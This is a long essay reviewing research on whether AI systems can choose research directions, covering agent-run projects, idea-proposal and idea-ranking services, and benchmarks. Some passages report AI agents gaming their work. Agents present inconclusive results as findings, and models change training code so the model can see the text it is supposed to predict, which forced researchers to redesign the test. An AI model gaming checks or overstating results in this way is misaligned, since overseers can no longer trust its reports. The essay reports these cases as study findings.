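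ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Those contributions might be choices of direction, but they might equally be very difficult engineering. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't easily tell which.

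### Two projects that agents ran themselves

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show more clearly where agents fail, because they let agents run entire projects. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credits for processors, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

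The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving the first an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the second 1. They objected more to unprincipled choices of data and experiments, and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, than to a lack of originality. The first paper's best mark was for originality, at 3 out of 4.

The agents had proposed directions that closely resembled the authors' own. They then ruled those directions out using small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and presented the inconclusive results as findings. Similarly, an agent might propose saving the edited text for last, try it on a model far too small to show any effect, and report that text order doesn't matter.

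Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and in dozens of rounds no reviewer recommended acceptance. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and continued in the same unpromising directions.

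These results count against the simple claim that AI systems are worst at choosing directions. The agents were reasonably good at generating approaches, but much worse at testing them fairly and deciding which ones to drop. They abandoned ambitious ideas too early and weak ones too late. Whether they could have chosen a question worth asking remains open, because the authors supplied the question.

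Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although the papers seem to have been bad enough that neither mattered much. A more serious limitation is that the original authors had spent months on their questions, and a person with six days might also have written something they would reject. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the results are better evidence about which abilities lag than about how far behind they are now.

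### Whether a specified problem already contains the direction

Automated researchers have done much better on problems that people specified in more detail. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers' methods beat human ideas on specified alignment failures, which are known ways a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended.

Anthropic describes a similar success in its June essay. In a project from April 2026, Claude-based agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score had a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor would do alone, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Anthropic measured how much of the gap a method closed:

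share of gap closed = (method's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a method that scored 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

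People choose part of the research direction when they build the test that an automated researcher will work on. Suppose a laboratory notices that its model praises bad essays whenever the user claims to have written them, and builds a test for this. The laboratory has decided that flattery deserves attention ahead of the model's other faults, and that a score on these essays is a fair measure of it. An automated researcher still has to decide whether to change the training examples, change what training rewards, or look for signs of flattery inside the model. Any of those could take many experiments and lead nowhere, so each is a research direction too.

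When someone gives an agent a specific failure to work on, they have already chosen the question but have usually left the approach open. An agent that finds a good approach is doing part of what people mean by choosing directions. Its success is therefore more than engineering, but it doesn't show that the agent could have chosen the question.

Even choosing an approach takes less taste when results can be scored quickly, because an agent that can try fifty methods and keep the best doesn't need to predict which one will work. The agents in Anthropic's project had roughly ten times as long as two people working for a week, who put in about 80 hours. Some of the agents' advantage may have come from running more experiments rather than from better taste.

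The scoring rules can also be wrong. Anthropic says that the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. The agents had done very well on the measure people gave them, but that measure was an imperfect guide to what the company wanted. Noticing this early and changing the measure or the question would have required strategic taste.

### Slow feedback and difficult checks

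AI has improved fastest on tasks such as speeding up a program, where a score is available within minutes and a machine can check it. This pattern therefore fits the claim about slow feedback and the claim about difficult checking equally well.

On the two rejected papers, the agents received prompt criticism, much of it accurate, and still didn't change direction. Neither slow feedback nor a lack of checking during those projects can explain that. Slow feedback could still be the underlying cause if it has kept developers from training models on enough long projects to learn when to start again.

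futureecon and Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, a blog post, make a version of this argument. They regard taste as the stage of research where AI contributes least, and say that environments for training it are hard to build because nobody can replay the history of technology to see where other choices would have led. That is a real obstacle, although they present no experiment to show how large it is. Past research does offer a partial way round it, since a model can learn from outcomes that are already known, as Tong and colleagues' did with citations.

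People, like machines, have trouble judging work that is hard to check. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their accept-or-reject decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Someone judging a proposal has even less information than those reviewers, who had finished papers to read. This lack of information also makes it hard to build a benchmark for ranking research ideas.

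It also makes progress on directions hard to measure. METR warned that the index behind its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration consists of easy-to-check tasks and may therefore overstate the real improvement. Kirgis and colleagues avoided that problem by finding experts on the exact question who were willing to spend days on a review, which is why they could test only two papers.

AI systems are making the choice of directions more pressing. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with its models, now come up with far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue. It can eventually see how the ones it pursues turn out, but it will learn much less about the ones it turns down.

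## Services that propose research ideas

Coming up with ideas is one of the four abilities that make up research taste, and it fits Drexler's description of a service well. A proposal service is a bounded tool that produces candidate research ideas on request. But people often choose much of the research direction themselves when they write the request.

### From a request to a shortlist

Si, Yang and Hashimoto built a well-documented proposal service to compare language models with human researchers in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024).

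The process starts with a goal that people choose. Si and colleagues limited the study to prompting, which means improving a language model's results by changing its instructions, partly because such projects need little computing power. They took seven topics from conferences' calls for papers, including bias, coding and factual accuracy. A typical request was for new prompting methods that would make models state fewer falsehoods. People had therefore picked the field, the problem and the kind of solution before the tool proposed anything, and an idea such as changing the order of a model's training text was outside the request.

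Next, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered background literature. It searched an academic database for up to 120 papers on the topic, scored them for relevance and interest, and kept the best. The researchers had told it to look for papers with computational experiments and to leave out surveys, position papers and analyses. This narrowed the question again, because a tool given mostly papers about new methods will probably propose new methods.

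The model then wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic. Each prompt included ten of the retrieved papers, the titles of ideas it had already produced, and example ideas that the researchers had summarised by hand from successful papers. The examples were another human influence on the results, since they showed the model what a good idea should look like.

Most of the 4,000 ideas were repeats. To find them, software turned each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared two lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

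similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two lists that point in the same direction score 1. The tool dropped any idea that scored above 0.8 against an earlier one, a cutoff the researchers chose by looking at examples. Only about 200 ideas per topic remained. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, so generating another 4,000 would have added little.

The tool wrote up the proposals in a template with fields for the problem, method, experiments and a fallback plan. A ranking step picked the shortlist. People had also designed the template, which suits a three-month project much better than an open-ended research programme.

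The repetition is a problem for Drexler's model as well as for this tool. He points out that engineers often seek several proposals and compare them, and he expects AI services to provide that diversity. This works only if the contributors are independent, and four thousand answers from one model amount to far fewer independent opinions. Switching between models may help less than it seems, because studies cited in *IdeaTaste* found that different models also produce similar ideas.

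### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Si and colleagues tested the tool by asking 49 researchers to write one idea each on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which ones people had written. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas. The overall scores were 4.85 and 4.68, a difference that could have been due to chance.

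The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best. Most of the researchers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas, which is close to typical. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea and hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 24 from the tool and 19 from people. They assigned ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and let the researchers adjust experimental details but not the central method. Projects took about 103 hours on average, and each ended in a short paper. A new group of reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

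| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas on paper than that the AI ideas were worse.

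Much of the drop seems to come from reviewers seeing experimental results. When they read a proposal, they often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. After the experiments, they could see that one elaborate AI-proposed method for making a model more empathetic barely beat a simple prompt. Some AI ideas also included studies with human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. But they did this for only six ideas, and leaving those out didn't change the result.

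Luck may explain a little of the decline. The 24 AI ideas started with an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while AI ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5, so some decline was likely. But luck is unlikely to account for a fall of almost two points.

Both studies used a model from 2024 and tested only prompting, so their scores are now weak evidence of what AI systems can do. The difficulty of judging ideas before testing them will probably last longer. An idea's scores before the experiments were mostly only weakly related to its scores afterward, and the AI ideas that had sounded most exciting tended to turn out less exciting than the others.

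### Comparing proposals with what the field did next

*IdeaTaste* judges research proposals by what researchers went on to do, rather than by reviewers' guesses. It gave six language models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which learn to predict how an environment will respond to actions. The models could search this literature, take notes and revise drafts before submitting a proposal. *IdeaTaste* compared their more than 90,000 proposals with 11,566 papers that people released in the same areas between January and August 2026.

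One comparison used citations. If A and B are the reference lists of a proposal and a paper, their overlap is the number of references they share divided by the number of different references in the two lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The benchmark finds the closest paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each paper, then combines the two averages. A group of models can't score well by copying one popular reading list, because most papers would then have no close proposal.

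The other comparison was between the documents' ideas. One language model summarised every document in five parts: the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another judged which parts matched. Rarer matches counted for more, because many papers share a motivation but few share a plan. If a fraction p of human papers match another human paper on some part, that part has a weight of −log₂ p, so the weight is 1 when half of papers match and 4 when one in sixteen do.

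Researchers don't duplicate each other's work very often either, so the benchmark also compares the 2026 papers with one another and uses the result as the human level. On average, the models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. In machine learning systems, for example, the human level for ideas was 13.6%, and 18% of that is about 2.4%. Even with up to 17 times as many proposals, the models remained far below the human level.

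The results for separate parts show where the models fell short. These are the shares of 2026 papers in machine learning systems that had a match, when the researchers assigned each proposal a broad topic:

| Part of the idea | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
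| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Both models matched problems far more often than approaches. This is partly because approaches are more specific, as the figures for human papers show, but the models also fell further behind people on approaches than on problems.

Some language models contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few at a time. Fetching an expert that isn't in memory causes a delay. A 2026 paper retrained the part of the model that picks experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI proposal identified the same problem but suggested predicting which experts would be needed and loading them early, without changing the model. A second proposal suggested the paper's approach.

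The researchers conclude that models struggle less with finding a field's directions than with turning them into concrete approaches. The claim about finding directions needs qualifying, because the models covered a field's directions well only when they had help. In automated research, the human papers addressed 200 distinct tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing as many proposals as there were papers, covered 36 when it chose freely, 125 when each proposal started from an assigned topic, and 192 when it could also consult earlier proposals. When it was given a map of popular tasks and methods instead, it covered only 39.

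This weakness may be easy to work around, because an allocator could hand out topics mechanically, as the benchmark did. But it is still a weakness in choosing directions. It shows up only across a large set of proposals, since any one of the 36 tasks may be a sensible choice. This is one reason *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also compares whole distributions of ideas.

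### Agreement and quality

Scoring proposals by how well they match a research community's choices measures conformity as well as taste. A proposal to load experts early might be better than the published approach and still count as a miss. *IdeaTaste* acknowledges that its scores describe what a community chose, without assuming that the community chose well.

Its results suggest that agreement with human ideas is a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. Human papers that matched an AI proposal scored 50.0 and those that didn't scored 49.0, so a match was almost no guide to a paper's quality.

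The expert ratings are better evidence that the proposals were weaker. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them human papers. The AI proposals scored about 4 points below the human papers on presentation but 20 points below on expected success. The proposals with no human counterpart did worst, mainly on expected success, but their overall rating was only about a point below that of the matched proposals.

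Even so, the comparison was biased towards the human papers. Reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated and may have marked them down for it. Most failed projects go unpublished, so the proposals were also competing with projects that had mostly succeeded. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, and stronger models might have done better.

### Searching a space and proposing a new one

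Drexler expected defining new search spaces to depend on human insight "for some time to come". An automated search looks through a set of options X for the option x with the highest score f(x). It can do this extremely well even if X leaves out the best option or f measures the wrong thing. In the text-order project, making order adjustable adds options to X, and f changes if researchers decide that answers to science questions matter more than coding.

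Language models have since greatly reduced the need for people to define the options in advance, as a follow-up to the ideation studies shows. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, gave models a working training program and let them propose any change they could describe in words. An automated system turned each idea into code, ran it and returned a score. In later rounds, the models combined ideas that had worked and tried new ones, and the share of new ones shrank over time.

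They tried this on two problems. The first was to improve a small model's mathematics, and the best recipe raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student on a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%, but the AI result was the best of hundreds of attempts, so a lead of 0.6 points means little. The second was to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The search cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, while the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

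Many of the proposals were new algorithms rather than new values for existing settings. Drexler's remark is therefore out of date for options within a chosen problem. But people still supplied the problem, starting code, data, score and time limit. During development, models repeatedly made changes that gave the small model access to text it was supposed to predict, so the researchers had to redesign the test to block such changes.

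Si and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas by rewarding it for good experimental results. This improved its average idea but not its best ones, because the model settled on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. That is a poor result for research, where one excellent idea can be worth more than a hundred slightly better ones. A laboratory that judges its proposal service by how often the ideas work could have the same problem.

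The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) released a smaller version of such a search called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this overnight. Instead of editing the code, the person writes a plain-English file setting out what to explore and which limits to respect. According to Data Science Dojo, a data science training company, Karpathy's two-day run completed about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements to code he had already spent a long time refining.

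An agent like this could rewrite the code that shuffles the training text even if nobody had made text order a setting, but it would keep the change only if the score improved within five minutes. If saving edited text for last helps only in long runs, or helps with science questions but not with the chosen score, the agent will discard a good idea. The person who writes the charter could allow longer runs or choose another score, but they would first need a reason to consider it.

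A laboratory could also ask a model to write the charter. Models did something similar in the free-choice version of IdeaTaste, where they received only a description of a research area and had to find their own problems. They could do it, so proposing new questions no longer strictly requires a person. But their choices clustered around a few tasks, and reviewers doubted that many of the proposals would work. Drexler's remark therefore still seems roughly right about finding good new questions and scores, at least for the models IdeaTaste tested.

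### Ideas are cheaper than tests

Autoresearch can be useful despite being wrong roughly 680 times in 700, because each test takes only five minutes. Tests in most sciences take longer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, argues that AI has made hypotheses abundant while testing them remains slow and expensive. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, can search for better algorithms if someone expresses the problem as code and provides a way to score solutions. In materials science, its best candidates are only leads until someone makes and measures each material.

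DeepMind's best-known service for proposing research ideas is Co-Scientist, which generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses. The microbiologist José Penadés gave it a problem his team had spent most of a decade on, without revealing their unpublished answer. Within two days it returned five explanations and ranked the team's own first. However, Penadés had supplied the question, and he could recognise the right answer only because his team had already done the experiments.

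In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked scarring. This is stronger evidence because the tests came after the proposals. But five drugs are a very small sample, DeepMind chose which cases to report, and the scientist had again chosen the problem.

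DeepMind also describes a conflict between accuracy and originality. A tool tuned to avoid errors may stay close to the existing literature, but tuning it for originality will lead to more mistakes. Mistakes are easier to catch in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof. Even there, Alex Davies, who leads some of DeepMind's work on mathematics, can imagine machines making the discoveries while people decide which questions to pursue next.

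Testing ideas in AI research is faster than running experiments that require growing cells, but it still takes a lot of time. Si and colleagues' tool produced 200 distinct ideas on a single topic. If each took 103 hours to carry out, testing them all would take one full-time researcher about ten years. Coding agents can now do much of that work, but large training runs remain expensive, so a laboratory still has to pick a few ideas to test.

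## Services that rank research ideas

One way to pick those few ideas is a ranking service, a bounded tool that orders candidate ideas by predicted success or value, usually by comparing two at a time. Given a research goal and a description of each idea, the tool predicts which will do better. For the text-order team, the goal might be better answers to science questions, and the two ideas might be saving the edited text for last and showing it to the model twice.

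Software can combine many such answers into a ranking of the whole list, for example by counting how often each idea wins. The usual measure of quality is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the ranker picks the idea that turned out better (random guessing would score about 50%).

Many published scores, including those of Tong and colleagues, count a pair as correct only if the model answers correctly when shown the two ideas in either order. Random guessing then scores 25%, although a model that guesses but picks the same idea both times scores 50%. This stricter score is never higher than ordinary pairwise accuracy and is usually a little lower.

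### Predicting which method will win

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used published results to determine which of two research ideas was better. They used a language model to extract methods and their scores from papers at leading AI conferences. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, to avoid comparing methods that different teams had tested under different conditions. The better idea was the one that performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems.

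This gave them 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and students checked the test pairs against the original papers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of their base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the model's training data could not have shown which idea won.

GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before special training, even with a tool that searched for relevant earlier papers. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, did little better. After further training on the 6,000 known outcomes, GPT-4.1 scored 77%. When Wen and colleagues instead trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored 48%. They suspect the written reasoning was poor, because it came from a model that could barely do the task.

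The system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, so it didn't seem to rely on the shortcut of always choosing the newer idea. That shortcut might have worked well, because papers usually report that their own method beats older ones. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead the system to choose them either. A language model suggested hundreds of other possible shortcuts, and most had little effect. The system did favour specialised ideas. In one test, it was right 81% of the time when the more specialised idea won and 62% when it lost.

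Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs of ideas about language models, with five people on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best expert for each topic would have raised the human score to 60%, but that overstates the experts' skill because it selects them by their results on the same pairs. The seven-pair gap could be luck. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair and hadn't just studied 6,000 past outcomes, as the system had. The comparison doesn't show whether the system beats a careful expert, but it suggests that quick expert forecasts are little better than guessing on pairs like these.

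The most realistic test used unpublished projects that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues' study of ideation and execution. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on, and was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. If most of the ideas failed, always predicting that the baseline would win would also have done well. The evidence that the system works on new ideas is therefore encouraging but thin.

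### Learning from leaderboards

Wen and colleagues thought GPT-4.1 succeeded partly because of its general ability and recent knowledge. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar score from a much smaller model. They collected results from Papers with Code, a website that listed the best scores on many benchmarks, shortly before it closed. From 724 of its leaderboards they made 11,488 pairs of ideas. The ideas in each pair shared a goal, and the one with the better score was the right answer. They then trained models that were small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

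One of these, Qwen3-8B, rose from 20% to 77.1% under strict scoring. GPT-5, a far larger model without the special training, scored 61.1%. So a small model can learn a lot about which kinds of method perform better on which kinds of benchmark.

This task is easier than forecasting, because the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas. A model that had learned which families of methods did well in a given year could use that to judge other methods from the same year. A laboratory needs predictions about later methods. Mule and colleagues also tested 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, with results from 2024 onwards. On these, the same model scored 45.7%, their best version 49.1% and GPT-5 46.0%. These pairs differed in both field and period, so it isn't clear which caused the drop.

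Their best version also scored 67.5% on test pairs borrowed from Wen and colleagues. That is well above guessing, but about ten points below what Wen and colleagues' own system scored on their pairs. Some of the skill evidently carries over from one collection of pairs to another.

Both studies measure the ability to forecast whether an idea will work, which is one of the four abilities that make up research taste. The ideas in each pair share a goal that somebody has already chosen, and a win counts the same whether that goal is important or trivial.

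### Predicting citations without seeing the results

Citations come closer to measuring whether a success matters, although they mix importance with whether the method worked. Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025), in *TastyBench*, tested whether models could predict them from the idea alone. They took 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, and ranked them by citation velocity, the rate at which each gathered citations over its first 15 months:

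V = dC/dt

where C is the number of citations so far and t is time. They estimated this rate by fitting a straight line. A language model then reduced each abstract to its technical idea, leaving out the results, and other models chose between the ideas two at a time. An Elo rating, the system chess players use, turned those choices into a ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when told that only citations mattered. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the real one, but those sections often discuss results.

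Tong and colleagues' models predicted citations much better, but the abstracts they read usually revealed the results. The 38 papers in *TastyBench* were also hard to rank because they were on closely related subjects and each had at least 20 citations. No human researchers tried the task, and newer models might do better. All the papers described work that had succeeded well enough to publish, so the test couldn't show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail.

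### Asking experienced researchers

A ranker can learn from expert judgement where no score exists. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and used the reviewers' soundness scores as the right answers. These scores mostly measure tactical taste, since a study can be sound even if its question is dull.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked for a broader judgement about AI safety research, where many questions have no convenient benchmark. They started with 93 proposals researchers had written for a four-month Anthropic fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and people discarded the bad questions and added their own, leaving 45. The same model then wrote dozens of proposals for each question, and automated filtering cut these to three for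 each question, or 135 in total.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the results. For each question, four of them scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Baig and colleagues could then check each pair's scores against those of the other pair, which had not taken part in that discussion.

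Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%, but it was 68% where the first researcher reported strong confidence, which was fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. The benchmark keeps only those high-confidence pairs where the researcher's scores also differed by at least two points, and it limits how often any proposal can appear. Agreement on the remaining 92 pairs is about 77%.

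That figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases. The filter didn't depend on whether the other researchers agreed, so the result isn't circular, but it is weak evidence about ordinary pairs of proposals, on which two experts agree about half the time, as they would by chance.

Experts can agree that rarely and still have some taste. Suppose one proposal in each pair is really better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

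q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.53 when q is about 0.62, so an expert could be right 62% of the time while agreeing with colleagues only slightly more often than chance. The estimate is very uncertain because 53% is so close to 50%, and q could be anywhere from 50% to roughly 70%. But it is a reason to ask several experts, because their independent mistakes will partly cancel out.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of 129 disagreements, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. An experiment could settle only the first kind of disagreement, because the second is about value. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about earlier work.

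The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest but only narrowly beat chance, and its score probably reflects some luck because it was the best of 19. It improved from 48% to 60% with more time to reason. It did much better when the two proposals answered different questions (69%) than when they answered the same one (31%), and a ranking service will often have to compare proposals that answer the same question. Models tended to reward the proposal that answered the question more directly, although their instructions told them to judge the research itself. When the researchers hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs, but there were only 18 such pairs.

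The gap between 60% and 77% probably overstates how far the models were behind, because the researchers had each talked to a colleague before giving their final scores, while each model judged alone. TASTE also measures agreement with researchers rather than whether the projects would succeed, since nobody carried them out. A model with better taste than the ten researchers would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

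### How much a ranking is worth

Accuracies of 64% and 77% don't measure how good the chosen idea will be, but a simple statistical model can estimate it. Suppose each idea has a true value V and the ranker gives it a score S, where V and S are jointly normal. This means that both follow a bell curve and that the average value of ideas rises linearly with their score. Let r be the correlation between V and S, which is 0 if the scores are useless and 1 if they are perfect.

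For two random ideas, the ranker is right when S₁ − S₂ has the same sign as V₁ − V₂. These differences are also jointly normal with correlation r, and a standard result gives the probability that their signs match:

p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Solving for r gives

r = sin(π(p − 1/2))

So a pairwise accuracy of 64% implies a correlation of about 0.43, and 77% implies about 0.75.

The next step is to choose the idea with the highest score. If scores and true values are measured in standard deviations from the average, an idea with score s has an expected true value of r × s. The highest of 100 independent scores is about 2.51 on average, so the chosen idea's expected true value is about 2.51r. That is 1.07 standard deviations above the average idea at 64% accuracy and 1.88 at 77%. The table gives results for other cases.

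| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation r | Best-scored of 10 ideas | Best-scored of 100 | Best-scored of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 64% | 0.43 | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.38 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Even an inaccurate ranker is useful, because choosing an idea at random gives an expected value of zero on this scale. But generating more ideas is a weak substitute for judging them better. At 64% accuracy, going from 100 ideas to 1,000 raises the expected value only from 1.07 to 1.38. A ranker with 77% accuracy choosing from ten ideas does slightly better than one with 64% accuracy choosing from 100.

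A laboratory will usually test more than one idea, which makes a weak ranker more useful. Suppose it uses the 64% ranker to cut 100 ideas to ten, tests all ten and keeps the best. If the tests are reliable, that idea will be about 2.15 standard deviations above average. The best of ten random ideas would be 1.54 above average, and the laboratory would have to test about 40 random ideas to reach 2.15, so in this model the ranker saves three-quarters of the experiments.

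The laboratory should nevertheless expect the top idea to disappoint. At 64% accuracy, the top-scoring idea out of 100 has, on average, a score of 2.51 but a value of 1.07, so more than half of its apparent advantage is error. People face the same problem. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues picked what they considered the best two of 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in the selection for Anthropic's fellowship without saying that an AI had written them. They came 37th and last out of 74.

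### Current models and past experiments

General-purpose models now forecast some experiments well without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI systems propose and make 288 changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions. Five models then predicted each new score from the original program, the idea and the altered code.

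Their main measure was R², the square of the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 0.49, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra with 0.38. Kimi K3 did worst with 0.13. Under the normal model, a ranker's top idea gives on average √R² of the gain from the truly best idea, or about 70% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5's correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 75%, close to what Wen and colleagues reached in 2025 only after training on thousands of outcomes.

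The tasks differed, though, and Bansal and colleagues made theirs easier in one respect. They asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, to spread the outcomes more evenly. Separating attempts to help from attempts to harm is easier than ranking ideas that all aim to help. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another, so a laboratory with a new kind of problem wouldn't know in advance how accurate the model would be.

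All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. Some underestimation is expected, because a forecaster with incomplete information should keep its predictions closer to the average than the outcomes will be. For an ideal forecaster, the slope of predictions plotted against outcomes would equal R². Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, above its R² of 0.49, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme.

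A laboratory can improve its ranker by giving it records of earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running models, from nine research settings at Amazon and elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 ranked changes whose test results it had not seen. In five settings, the average rank correlation between its predictions and the results was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. If predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution, this corresponds to picking the better of two changes 79% of the time instead of 68%.

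In the one setting where Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, the weakest model with records ranked the changes better than the strongest model without them. More reasoning helped much less than records did. Records from other settings raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five training recipes. But they could mislead a simpler statistical method that looked up similar past changes. For a recipe that already used the Muon optimiser, this method predicted that a variant of Muon would help, because such changes had mostly helped elsewhere. The variant made the model worse, as Opus 5 had predicted even without any records.

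These results suggest that forecasting depends heavily on experience with the specific system, much as it does for people. Companies that keep good logs therefore have an advantage, since the experiments behind this study used about 172,000 hours of processor time.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The normal model assumes that the test pairs resemble the pairs a laboratory will need to judge. Mule and colleagues left out close contests, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations. On a bell curve, about 43% of random pairs would be closer than that. In the normal model, the accuracy for a pair whose true values differ by d standard deviations is

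p(d) = Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²)))

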